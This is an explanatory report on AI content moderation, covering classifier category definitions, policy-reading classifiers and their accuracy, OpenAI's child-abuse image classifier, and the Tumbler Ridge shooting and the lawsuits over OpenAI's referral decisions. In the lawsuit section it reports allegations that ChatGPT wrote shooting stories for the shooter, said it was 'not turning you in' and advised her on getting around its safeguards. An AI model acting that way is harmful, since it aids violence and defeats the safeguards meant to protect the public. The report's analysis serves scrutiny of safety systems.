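Llama Guard and AILuminate treat endorsing violence as a problem when the violence is a crime. Endorsing Caesar's murder counts if the classifier doesn't take into account how long ago it happened. The school essay defending the Normandy landings doesn't count, because the landings were an act of war rather than a violent crime. This sensibly exempts arguments about just war, but the classifier has to distinguish lawful violence from unlawful violence, which is hard for revolutions.

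#### The message to the colleague

The message contains no threat and doesn't mention a protected attribute, but OpenAI's harassment category covers it because the target can be anyone. For example, OpenAI specifies that hateful content about chess players counts as harassment, since they aren't a protected group.

Microsoft counts personal insults as hate. Its example of low-severity hate is a person telling someone that they hate them and calling them stupid, while bullying and insults are rated medium. The category therefore covers quarrels between coworkers, which would surprise a developer who expected only racism and the like from its name.

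Mistral's hate category covers bullying only when it is based on a protected attribute, and its violence category requires physical violence, so the message fits neither. It also fits no category in Llama Guard or AILuminate, whose hate categories concern personal characteristics. All five lists would cover the message if it mocked the colleague's stammer.

#### The parent's question

OpenAI defines sexual content as content meant to arouse, so the question doesn't qualify, and it isn't a request for instructions on committing a crime. Microsoft's definitions allow it as education, but they place grooming itself at the high level of the same sexual category. A classifier that scored the question by its subject rather than its purpose could move it from the bottom of the scale to the top.

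Mistral's current crime category covers content that "describes or promotes illegal activities", and a useful answer to the parent has to describe an illegal activity. Mistral's previous list had a joint category for dangerous and criminal content, whose description mentioned promoting illegal activities but not describing them. When the company split that category in two, it apparently widened the definition to include crime reporting and safety advice.

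A model's answer is more likely to be flagged than the user's question, because the answer contains the details. OpenAI warns that even a refusal or other safety-minded response can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. Mistral's built-in guardrails avoid this by checking only what the user sends, though developers can also send the model's answers to Mistral's separate moderation service.

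### Classifiers that read the policy

Developers who find that no category fits can build their own. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a preview feature for training custom categories. Customers have to provide examples and train the category, then repeat the work whenever their policy changes substantially.

Another kind of classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reads a written policy each time it judges a text. An employer could give it a rule against messages that tell a colleague he is disliked, with an exception for formal complaints, and later change that rule without retraining the model.

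Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories is correct, since the same text can be fine for a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health site. Mistral's hosted moderation service still uses fixed categories. Shieldstral, a model that takes a policy as input, is free to download, but Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that developers have to run it themselves.

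The design is simple enough to follow step by step. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe an input with three parts: an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the text to judge. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns them into a score:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

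If the number for "yes" is 2 and the number for "no" is 0, the score is about 0.88. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5, so it would flag the text.

The hard part is training the model to check only for the category in the question. A model that has only learned to recognise unsafe text will output "yes" to any question about a threatening message, including whether it contains sexual content. Calvi and colleagues therefore paired the same harmful text with two questions, one about a category it fit and one about a neighbouring category it didn't. They also used a language model to rewrite safe texts so that each broke one rule but not a neighbouring one. These rewrites made up 4.4 million of the about 54 million training examples.

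The rewrites made a large difference. Before the researchers added them, the model had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0% on policies it hadn't seen, so it was usually right when it flagged something but missed more than half of the violations. Afterwards, recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 75.9%. F1, a measure that combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), rose from 61.1% to 84.4%, although a business particularly worried about false alarms might have preferred the first version. Combining several versions of the model later raised precision to 92.0%, with a recall of 85.7%.

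### Published accuracy

The results below come from different tests, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that tool is better than the others.

| Tool | How it works | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Fixed categories | Public data, September 2024 | 0.832 for harassment, 0.872 for sexual content involving minors and 0.875 for violence, where 1 is perfect |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, from Alibaba | Fixed categories | 1,400 clearly harmful or clearly benign requests | Caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged 0.0% of benign ones |
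| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Reads a policy | General safety tests; unfamiliar policies | F1 of 84.9%; 94.1% |
| Shieldstral 3B | Reads a policy | The same two | F1 of 84.9%; 91.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from Nvidia | Reads a policy or uses a default list | Nine sets of custom-policy tests | F1 between 0.72 and 1.00 |

OpenAI's figures summarise precision and recall across all thresholds. The figure for threats is 0.637, lower than for ordinary harassment. This may be partly because threats were rare in the test data, since this measure tends to fall when a category is rare.

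Mistral's researchers ran the comparison in the third and fourth rows, and their own model, Shieldstral, scored lower than OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on unfamiliar policies, which makes the result more believable. Calvi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to gpt-oss-safeguard's size and partly to its reasoning through a policy before answering. This reasoning makes it slower than Shieldstral, which answers with a single word.

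In the test of unfamiliar policies, a model has to tell apart different types of harm, such as physical violence and kidnapping. That is easier than telling a defence of an assassination from a report that someone else defended it. A score of 94.1% is good evidence that these models can follow a new list of categories, but much weaker evidence that they can apply a ban on justifying violence.

A model's performance also depends heavily on how the policy is worded. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports an F1 of 1.00 on a language-learning policy and 0.72 on a game policy. When the model reasoned before answering, its score rose to 0.83 on the game policy but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film policy. A developer would therefore have to test each policy with and without reasoning.

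Fixed categories don't seem to be a disadvantage when the cases are clear. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested specialised classifiers and general chatbots instructed to act as moderators on content moderation. The best of each kind caught about the same share of harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a specialised classifier, took 0.19 seconds per request, while gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that caught 93.5%, took 0.72. That difference matters to a chat app that checks every message.

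The researchers deliberately left out borderline material. We could not learn much about a tool's performance on this test from any of the three harmless texts above, because the Brutus essay is the kind of text on which reasonable people disagree. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to handle such texts, a third label between safe and unsafe called "Controversial". Developers can decide whether to treat it as a violation. Waibl and colleagues did, and Qwen3Guard still flagged none of their 300 benign requests.

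### Wrong flags in ordinary traffic

Even when a moderation tool has a small error rate, most of its flags can be wrong, because most messages are harmless. Suppose an app receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 break its rules. A tool that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of everything else will flag 95 bad messages and 495 innocent ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. If the tool wrongly flags just 1% of innocent messages, about half of its flags are still mistakes. A test with no wrong flags on 300 benign requests can't rule out a true rate of 1%.

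This seems to happen in practice. *Bielik Guard* tested its own Polish classifier and several rivals on a random sample of real user prompts. It found that 77.65% of its classifier's flags were correct, compared with 13.62% for Llama Guard 3 and 11.36% for a small version of Qwen3Guard.

About six in seven of Llama Guard's flags were therefore wrong. *Bielik Guard* (2026) comes from the makers of the winning model, who had a stake in the result, and the prompts were all in Polish. But the test judged each tool by its own categories and default threshold, so Llama Guard's low figures aren't simply the result of holding it to someone else's rules.

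Harmless replies can be harder to judge than harmless requests. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, a small general model from Mistral wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless requests but 6.9% of the harmless exchanges that included a chatbot's reply. An app using it to check replies could withhold about one harmless reply in fourteen.

Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in their first results. The same small model had caught about 97% of harmful requests, suspiciously more than competing tools, and another Mistral model had written some of the test material. After the researchers had those texts paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other tools' scores barely changed. They concluded that it had been picking up traces of the other Mistral model's writing style. Many safety tests now use machine-written examples, so other published scores could have the same problem.

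### When tools disagree

Developers who switch moderation tools may unintentionally change their policy on hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, on sentences built from interchangeable parts. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some sentences also called for exclusion or harm. The researchers could change one part at a time to see which part affected a system's result.

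Mistral's service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, and OpenAI's was less consistent than others, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication. Results were more similar across systems for attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation than for attacks based on education, class or personal interests.

The differences in category lists probably explain some of this variation. Under OpenAI's definitions, an attack on people without degrees is harassment and not hate, while Mistral has no harassment category. But the lists can't explain all of the variation, because the systems also varied widely on statements about Christians, and religion is a protected attribute in both lists.

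In *Lost in Moderation*, a larger audit of the tools' mistakes, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to older versions of five commercial services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. They wrongly flagged people arguing against hate speech or reclaiming a slur, and missed hateful statements that avoided slurs and group names. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

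For harassment, this suggests that a tool may catch a crude insult but miss a polite message meant to make a colleague miserable. The audit tested hate speech, however, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

Better training could reduce these errors, but some may come from the written categories. Microsoft's low level of hate includes "positive characterization or protection of the Identity groups", so an app that filters from low upward could remove a sentence defending a minority. Yet Microsoft's example of a safe sentence is a statement that the police should not kill or mistreat Black people, so developers have to guess whether a defence of a group counts as safe or low.

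## OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

OpenAI's general moderation tool checks only text for sexual content involving minors. On 16 November 2026, the company released a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which vetted organisations can use for free. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier. According to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, no company had published a model card for this kind of classifier before. ROOST has connected the classifier to its own review software, Coop.

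### Known images and new ones

Providers can check images at several points. For the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI runs a text classifier on the user's request, an image classifier on any uploaded picture, and a final check on the finished picture before the user sees it. Runway, which makes video generators, also checks its training data. Its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep out sexual content involving minors or adults. Excluding adult sexual content as well as CSAM addresses the Internet Watch Foundation's concern that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex.

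Hash matching finds images that someone has already identified as abuse. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in two places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The software counts the differences and reports a match if there are few enough.

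OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* names PhotoDNA, which Microsoft co-developed, as one technology of this kind. Providers need a classifier for images that aren't on any list yet. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* calls image classifiers uniquely capable of finding abuse material that is new or not widely circulated. Generated images are nearly always new, so a provider that checks its model's outputs must rely mostly on a classifier.

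### Training on material that is illegal to own

A company can't build its own collection of child sexual abuse images to train a classifier, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI instead worked with NCMEC, which helped design, train and evaluate the classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the partnership let OpenAI use access-controlled data from past cases.

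The people who label those images need a definition of abuse, and definitions differ. US federal law excludes drawings from its definition of child pornography, while Canadian law includes them. The model card defines the categories OpenAI used, but Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the field has no common standard. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, to perform differently.

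The classifier scores how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse, based on the image's visual features. It gives a separate signal for whether the abuse image may be AI-generated. OpenAI claims that no other widely available classifier has such a signal, according to Newsroom America. The model card also covers internal signals for severe subcategories of abuse.

The AI signal can help reviewers decide what to look at first, since a new photograph may show a child whom the police could still rescue, while a wholly invented picture doesn't. But some AI-made images involve real victims. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains that some of this material consists of ordinary photographs of real children that someone has manipulated. A reviewer who left every AI-made image until last could overlook a child whose classmate or relative is making the pictures. If the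 signal wrongly marked a photograph as AI-made, the reviewer could also overlook a child in immediate danger.

### Precision and recall in a million uploads

Recall and precision, the measures that describe text classifiers, apply to images in the same way:

recall = abusive images flagged / all abusive images

precision = abusive images flagged / all images flagged

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images, of which 100 show abuse. The classifier detects 90% of these 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

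| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All images | About 1,090 | About 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 1,090, or about 8%. Roughly eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes, even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9% of innocent images. Text moderation tools have the same problem, but it is worse here because abuse images are so rare among ordinary uploads.

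A stricter threshold would reduce false flags. If it lowered the false alarm rate to 0.01% and recall to 70%, the classifier would flag 70 abusive images and about 100 innocent ones, for a precision of about 41%. It would also miss 20 more abusive images.

Precision depends on the mix of images as well as on the classifier. If OpenAI tested the first version on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 innocent images, the classifier would flag 900 of the abusive images and one innocent one, for a precision of 99.9%. ROOST notes that the model card explains this difference in precision between a test set and real traffic. A company that saw only the 99.9% figure might decide it didn't need reviewers.

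### The test on ChatGPT uploads

OpenAI tested its classifier on photographs and AI-generated images held back from training, and on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. In the test on uploads, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

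The doubling in precision follows mostly from the drop in flagged images. If the old tool flagged 100 images and the new one flags 52, and both sets contain the same number of abusive images, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9.

This also puts a rough limit on the old tool's precision. The new tool's 52 flags can contain at most 52 abusive images, so at least about 48 of the old tool's 100 flags were mistakes, and the real number could be much higher. In the example of a million uploads, a 48% cut would reduce the flags from 1,090 to about 567. If 90 of those were still abusive images, precision would rise from 8% to 16%, and about five out of six flags would still be wrong.

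Finding the same number of abusive images as the old tool also doesn't show that the classifier finds most of them, since both tools could be missing many of the same images. To measure recall on live uploads, reviewers have to look at images that neither tool flagged. If 100 images in a million are abusive, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, so reviewers would have to look at a very large number of private pictures to get a reliable figure. A test set avoids this because people have already labelled every image, but it may not resemble what users upload.

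AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) cautions that other services may get different results. For example, a site where parents store family albums would have far more innocent pictures of children in the bath than ChatGPT does, so the tool would probably flag more images by mistake.

### What the early partners found

Three companies tried the classifier before its release. fal runs image and video models for developers, invideo AI makes a video generator, and SafetyKit sells moderation software. Their results measure different things:

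| Company | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as novel CSAM | How many abusive images got a lower score |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How many of the other cases were false alarms |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | How many innocent drawings it flagged |

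fal's figure is the closest to a measure of precision. It is far above the 8% in the worked example, partly because it covers only the images the classifier was most confident about. A service that makes pictures on request may also attract a higher share of abuse than one with a million ordinary uploads. The remaining 28% weren't necessarily innocent, because an abuse image that was already on a hash list wouldn't count as novel.

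invideo AI's figure looks much worse, but a ban depends on the company's own rules as well as on the image. It might ban someone only after a second offence, or decide that a picture breaks its policy without deserving a ban. One can't conclude from the two figures that the classifier works three times better at fal.

SafetyKit's result is closer to a measure of recall and suggests that the classifier can find material well outside the US federal definition. This is useful for companies that ban sexualised drawings of children. It also means a flag doesn't establish that a user has committed a crime, even when the classifier is right about what the picture shows.

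### Human review and the cost of a wrong accusation

OpenAI immediately bans people who upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. If it did this automatically in the worked example, and each flagged image came from a different user, it would correctly ban and report 90 people but wrongly accuse about 1,000 others of a serious crime. Some would be parents who had photographed a rash for a doctor. A few might face a police investigation before anyone looked at the picture properly.

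According to AiSeek, OpenAI accepts that a score can't establish that an image shows abuse and that experts have to review the image. ROOST says organisations applying for OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Other providers use scores similarly. Google's classifier, for example, gives each file a priority for review, and Google's partners act only after a person has looked at the file.

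Human review reduces wrong accusations but doesn't eliminate them. If reviewers mistakenly confirmed 2% of the 1,000 false flags, they would accuse 20 innocent people. At the same error rate, they would accuse about ten from the 477 false flags that remained after a 48% cut. So a more precise classifier protects users even when a person makes every final decision.

It also reduces the burden on reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues cite the mental health risks of looking at large amounts of traumatic material. Each false flag also harms the user, even if the reviewer clears it at once, because a stranger has looked at what may be a private family photograph.

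People have disputed for years how serious these harms are. In 2023 a group of academics argued against a European plan to scan private messages, warning that scanning just one app would produce "millions of errors every day". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what that estimate was based on, and said that people had made the same argument against PhotoDNA but "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

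The Centre's reply is convincing about hash matching but much less so about classifiers. PhotoDNA compares an image with known abuse images, so an innocent family photograph would cause a false match only if it very closely resembled one of them. A classifier has to judge pictures nobody has seen before. The academics' figure is plausible for a classifier on a very large service. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an app that carried a billion images a day would produce a million false flags daily. But the number of people wrongly accused would depend on what happens after an image is flagged.

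For small companies, reviewing flagged images can be a bigger obstacle than detecting them. ROOST says thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing, while a few companies send most reports. Its Coop software gives small companies a place to review flagged images, keep records and report to NCMEC. If many of them start using it, the number of reports could rise sharply without any increase in abuse.

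### The gap in detection for Black children

The most worrying result in the model card is that the classifier misses more of the abusive images tagged as Black. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal flagged about 61.3% of these images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others. If the test set resembles real cases, a child in an image tagged as Black is about two and a half to four times as likely to be missed as a child in an image from another group.

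Reviewers are less likely to see an image that the classifier misses, so it may take longer to reach a hash list, and until it does, other companies can't match copies of it. The gap in the classifier could therefore carry over to hash matching, even though hash matching takes no account of what a child looks like.

The published figures don't show the cause. The training data may have contained too few such images, or those images may have differed in lighting or quality. Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise the use of US racial labels as categories, because they don't measure physical features such as skin tone. Two children with the same label can look very different, so a test that used skin tone might identify the problem more precisely.

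OpenAI could lower the threshold to catch more of the missed images, but this would also produce more false flags for everyone. Lowering it only for Black children would require software to guess a child's race first, and would probably send more innocent photographs of Black families for review. Better training data would be preferable, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for it.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the racial gap and say it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They argue that companies keep quiet about such results because they fear criticism or legal liability, and that this silence leaves customers unable to set sensible thresholds or decide when to bring in a reviewer. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, a partner in the launch. The group therefore isn't completely independent of the project, which is a reason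 for some caution about its praise but not about its criticism of the gap.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is worse than its rivals because, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, other developers don't publish model cards for theirs. They think other abuse classifiers are likely to have similar gaps, since earlier research found racial disparities in text moderation and image filtering. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't indicate how large the gaps would be. A customer who left OpenAI for a competitor because of the 61.3% figure might get a classifier with a lower figure.

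ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The first weakness is serious because very young children can't report abuse themselves. The lack of video tests matters because AI-made abuse videos increased far faster than images in 2025, according to the IWF.

Even if every company published a model card, the results might not be comparable, because each company would probably use its own test images and definitions. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of these classifiers. A shared benchmark would require an organisation that can lawfully hold the images and run each company's classifier on them.

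### Why safety tests can be a crime

Testing whether an image generator will make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is legally harder than testing a classifier that detects it. Someone with lawful access to existing abuse images can run the classifier on them, but testing the generator requires trying to make new ones, and the tester would produce illegal material if the safeguards failed. OpenAI says that this kind of testing, known as red teaming, is illegal in the United States with CSAM, "even simulated".

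Developers can still test some layers of protection. OpenAI's filter on requests works before the image model runs, so a tester could disconnect the generator and check whether the filter blocks a prohibited request. This wouldn't show what the generator would do with a request the filter missed. The most direct test would be to try to generate the prohibited images, which only someone willing to break the law would do. Runway says it tests its models "to the extent legally permissible".

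OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection to responsible efforts to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate harmful AI-generated content. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, the company also asks states to update their laws on child exploitation while encouraging "rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers". But a state can only change its own criminal law, so a tester in New York could still face federal charges unless Congress also created an exception.

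The British government's plan for approved testers, announced in November 2025, is narrower. It would let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF.

A general protection for responsible testing would help small developers, but an offender could claim to be a researcher, and a court would have to decide whether he was. Authorisation makes that excuse much harder to use, because a tester either has permission or doesn't. But a small developer without permission would have to find an approved organisation willing to test its model, possibly after a long wait, or release the model without the test.

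## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: when violent chats are reported to police

US law specifies what OpenAI must do when it finds a child sexual abuse image, but not when it finds a user describing gun violence. In June 2025 the company closed the account of one such user in northern British Columbia but didn't call the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that around two dozen people were injured.

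### What happened to the account

OpenAI gave its version in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, sixteen days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

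Staff did at least discuss calling the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports OpenAI's confirmation that employees considered a referral and concluded that the chats didn't warrant one. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described employees as concerned, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). (The RCMP is Canada's national police force.)

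Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her. According to O'Leary, the company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

OpenAI failed in two ways. People read the first account's chats and misjudged the danger, and the company didn't know whose account the second one was. A lower threshold for calling the police would have helped with the first account, but it can't help with chats that no reviewer connects to a known risk.

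It is hard to know whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, CP24 reports. A tip from OpenAI might have added little to what they already knew, or it might have made officers worry about guns. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026).

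### Three decisions about one user

The reviewers in June 2025 made three separate judgements, and got "yes" twice and "no" once:

| Question | What it depends on | Answer in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text violate the policy? | The words and their context | Yes |
| Does the account deserve a ban? | How serious the violation is, and the user's behaviour over time | Yes |
| Does the case warrant a referral? | How likely the user is to hurt someone, and how soon | No |

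The questions about the text and the account concern what a user has already done. To decide whether to refer the user to police, reviewers have to predict what that person will do offline, and they can see only part of the person's life.

Whether a message breaks OpenAI's rules is a separate question from whether the user may carry out violence. A tenant's message threatening to punch the landlord on Friday violates the rule against threats, but a reviewer who learned that the tenant was writing dialogue for a play would drop the case. A question about when a school lets out breaks no rule, but it might matter more than any number of obscene rants if the user had threatened a teacher the day before. OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety allows for this, since reviewers look for policy violations "and/or" signs that a user may carry out an act of violence.

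According to the same statement, only a limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. OpenAI discloses most bans for violence only to the user.

Banning a user without referring her to the police is an awkward compromise. She learns from the ban that someone noticed. If she returns under another name and the company doesn't recognise her, its reviewers can't connect the new account to what they knew about her, and the police never had that information. Leaving the account open to monitor it would be worse, though, because the company would knowingly keep serving someone who might be planning a murder.

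### How the referral threshold changed

The public first heard much about these referrals in August 2025, two months after the ban, from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. After the shooting OpenAI restated its threshold to reporters, in words that NDTV carried, and then described looser criteria in the letter to Solomon. The April statement has the most recent wording:

| Date | When OpenAI refers a user to police |
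|---|---|
| August 2025 | It "may refer" a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| February 2026, to reporters | The case must involve an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others |
| February 2026, to the minister | The criteria are "more flexible", since a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" |
| April 2026 | "we notify law enforcement" when chats indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

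The most important change is that a reviewer can now refer a user to police even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or timing for violence. Under the older approach, the absence of these details seems to have counted heavily against a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

The April wording also replaces "may refer" with "notify", which sounds like a promise. It drops "serious physical" as well, so, read literally, it covers the punch on Friday. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, because in the same statement it reserves in-depth investigation for "potentially serious, real-world harm".

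Every version of the threshold has included the word "imminent", which is the hardest part to reconcile with this case. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the reviewers were right that no attack was imminent, and they applied the threshold as written. Yet O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account to police if it discovered it today, though that is easy to say after the attack. The company must therefore be using "imminent" more loosely than usual, and it hasn't published its definition.

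According to the letter, the work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", probably before the shooting. OpenAI says those criteria would have covered the June 2025 case, but the police heard about it only after the attack, so it seems nobody applied them to users the company had already banned. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

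### What the families and the province allege

Families of seven people who were killed or injured sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation and called its conduct inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then sued OpenAI too (Moon, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

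The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Their central allegation is that in June 2025 OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but can't yet prove it.

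Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He told Bond that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving its reputation more weight than the danger.

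OpenAI's admission that staff debated a referral is consistent with both accounts. The investigators could have recommended a referral and been overruled, or they could have discussed it and decided against it themselves. Internal messages from that month would presumably show which happened.

Amended complaints filed on 8 December allege that ChatGPT repeatedly wrote stories at Van Rootselaar's request in which she carried out shootings, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026). When she said she also planned to attack a shopping mall, it allegedly told her that it was "not turning you in". The filings also claim that she had played out the school scenario dozens of times, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. The magazine Mother Jones had earlier reported that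 ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first argued that the cases are in the wrong country. In its September motions, it pointed out that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, and that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

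In December OpenAI added that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. The company concedes that there is "no question" that the chats had violent content, but says that none of them mentioned the school or any plaintiff, and that the complaints quote them selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that by the company's count ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

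These numbers help OpenAI rebut the claim that ChatGPT assisted the user, although they leave out how many violent requests it granted. But they may also support a claim of negligence, because the user made 1,800 requests that ChatGPT treated as objectionable. That is a strong warning sign, and a plaintiff will ask why OpenAI didn't count the refusals.

OpenAI adds that she complained about its autumn 2025 updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This was months after the ban, so she must have been using her second account. The drop is some evidence that the stricter model put her off, but she may have taken the same requests to a company that knew nothing about her.

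Outsiders may soon be able to judge the quotations for themselves. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chats entirely and allowed only narrow redactions, for example of specific guidance on making weapons. The two sides had yet to argue over the complete logs.

### The comparison with a psychotherapist

A therapist who hears a patient threaten someone can have a legal duty to act. The rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

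OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn". Much of the argument depends on two features of the rule, the relationship and the victim.

A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge how serious a threat is, and can change the treatment, while an OpenAI reviewer sees flagged text from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. That difference favours the company, but only partly, because by June 2025 OpenAI had an investigations team that read such chats and decided which ones to refer to police. People also confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, which OpenAI gives as a reason for not referring users who talk of harming themselves.

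A bigger difficulty for the families is that a therapist's duty protects only someone whom the therapist could identify. If OpenAI is right about the chats, no reader could have identified the school or anyone in it. The families need a broader rule that requires a company to tell the police when it learns of a danger to the public at large. A court could create one, but that would go well beyond *Tarasoff*. The answer might also be different under British Columbia's law, which is one reason the dispute over which court should hear the case matters.

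Altman wrote in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology is consistent with the defence, since a person can regret not doing something the law didn't require. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

A new duty to report threats would also affect how closely companies watch their users. A company could reduce its liability by reading fewer chats if the duty covered only threats that employees had read. If the duty covered threats that the company should have found, the safest policy would be to scan everything and report anything doubtful. A column on michaelgeist.ca (2026), the website of the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, calls the wish to hold someone responsible understandable, but warns that liability for not reporting private chats would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance.

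### When the violence is in a story

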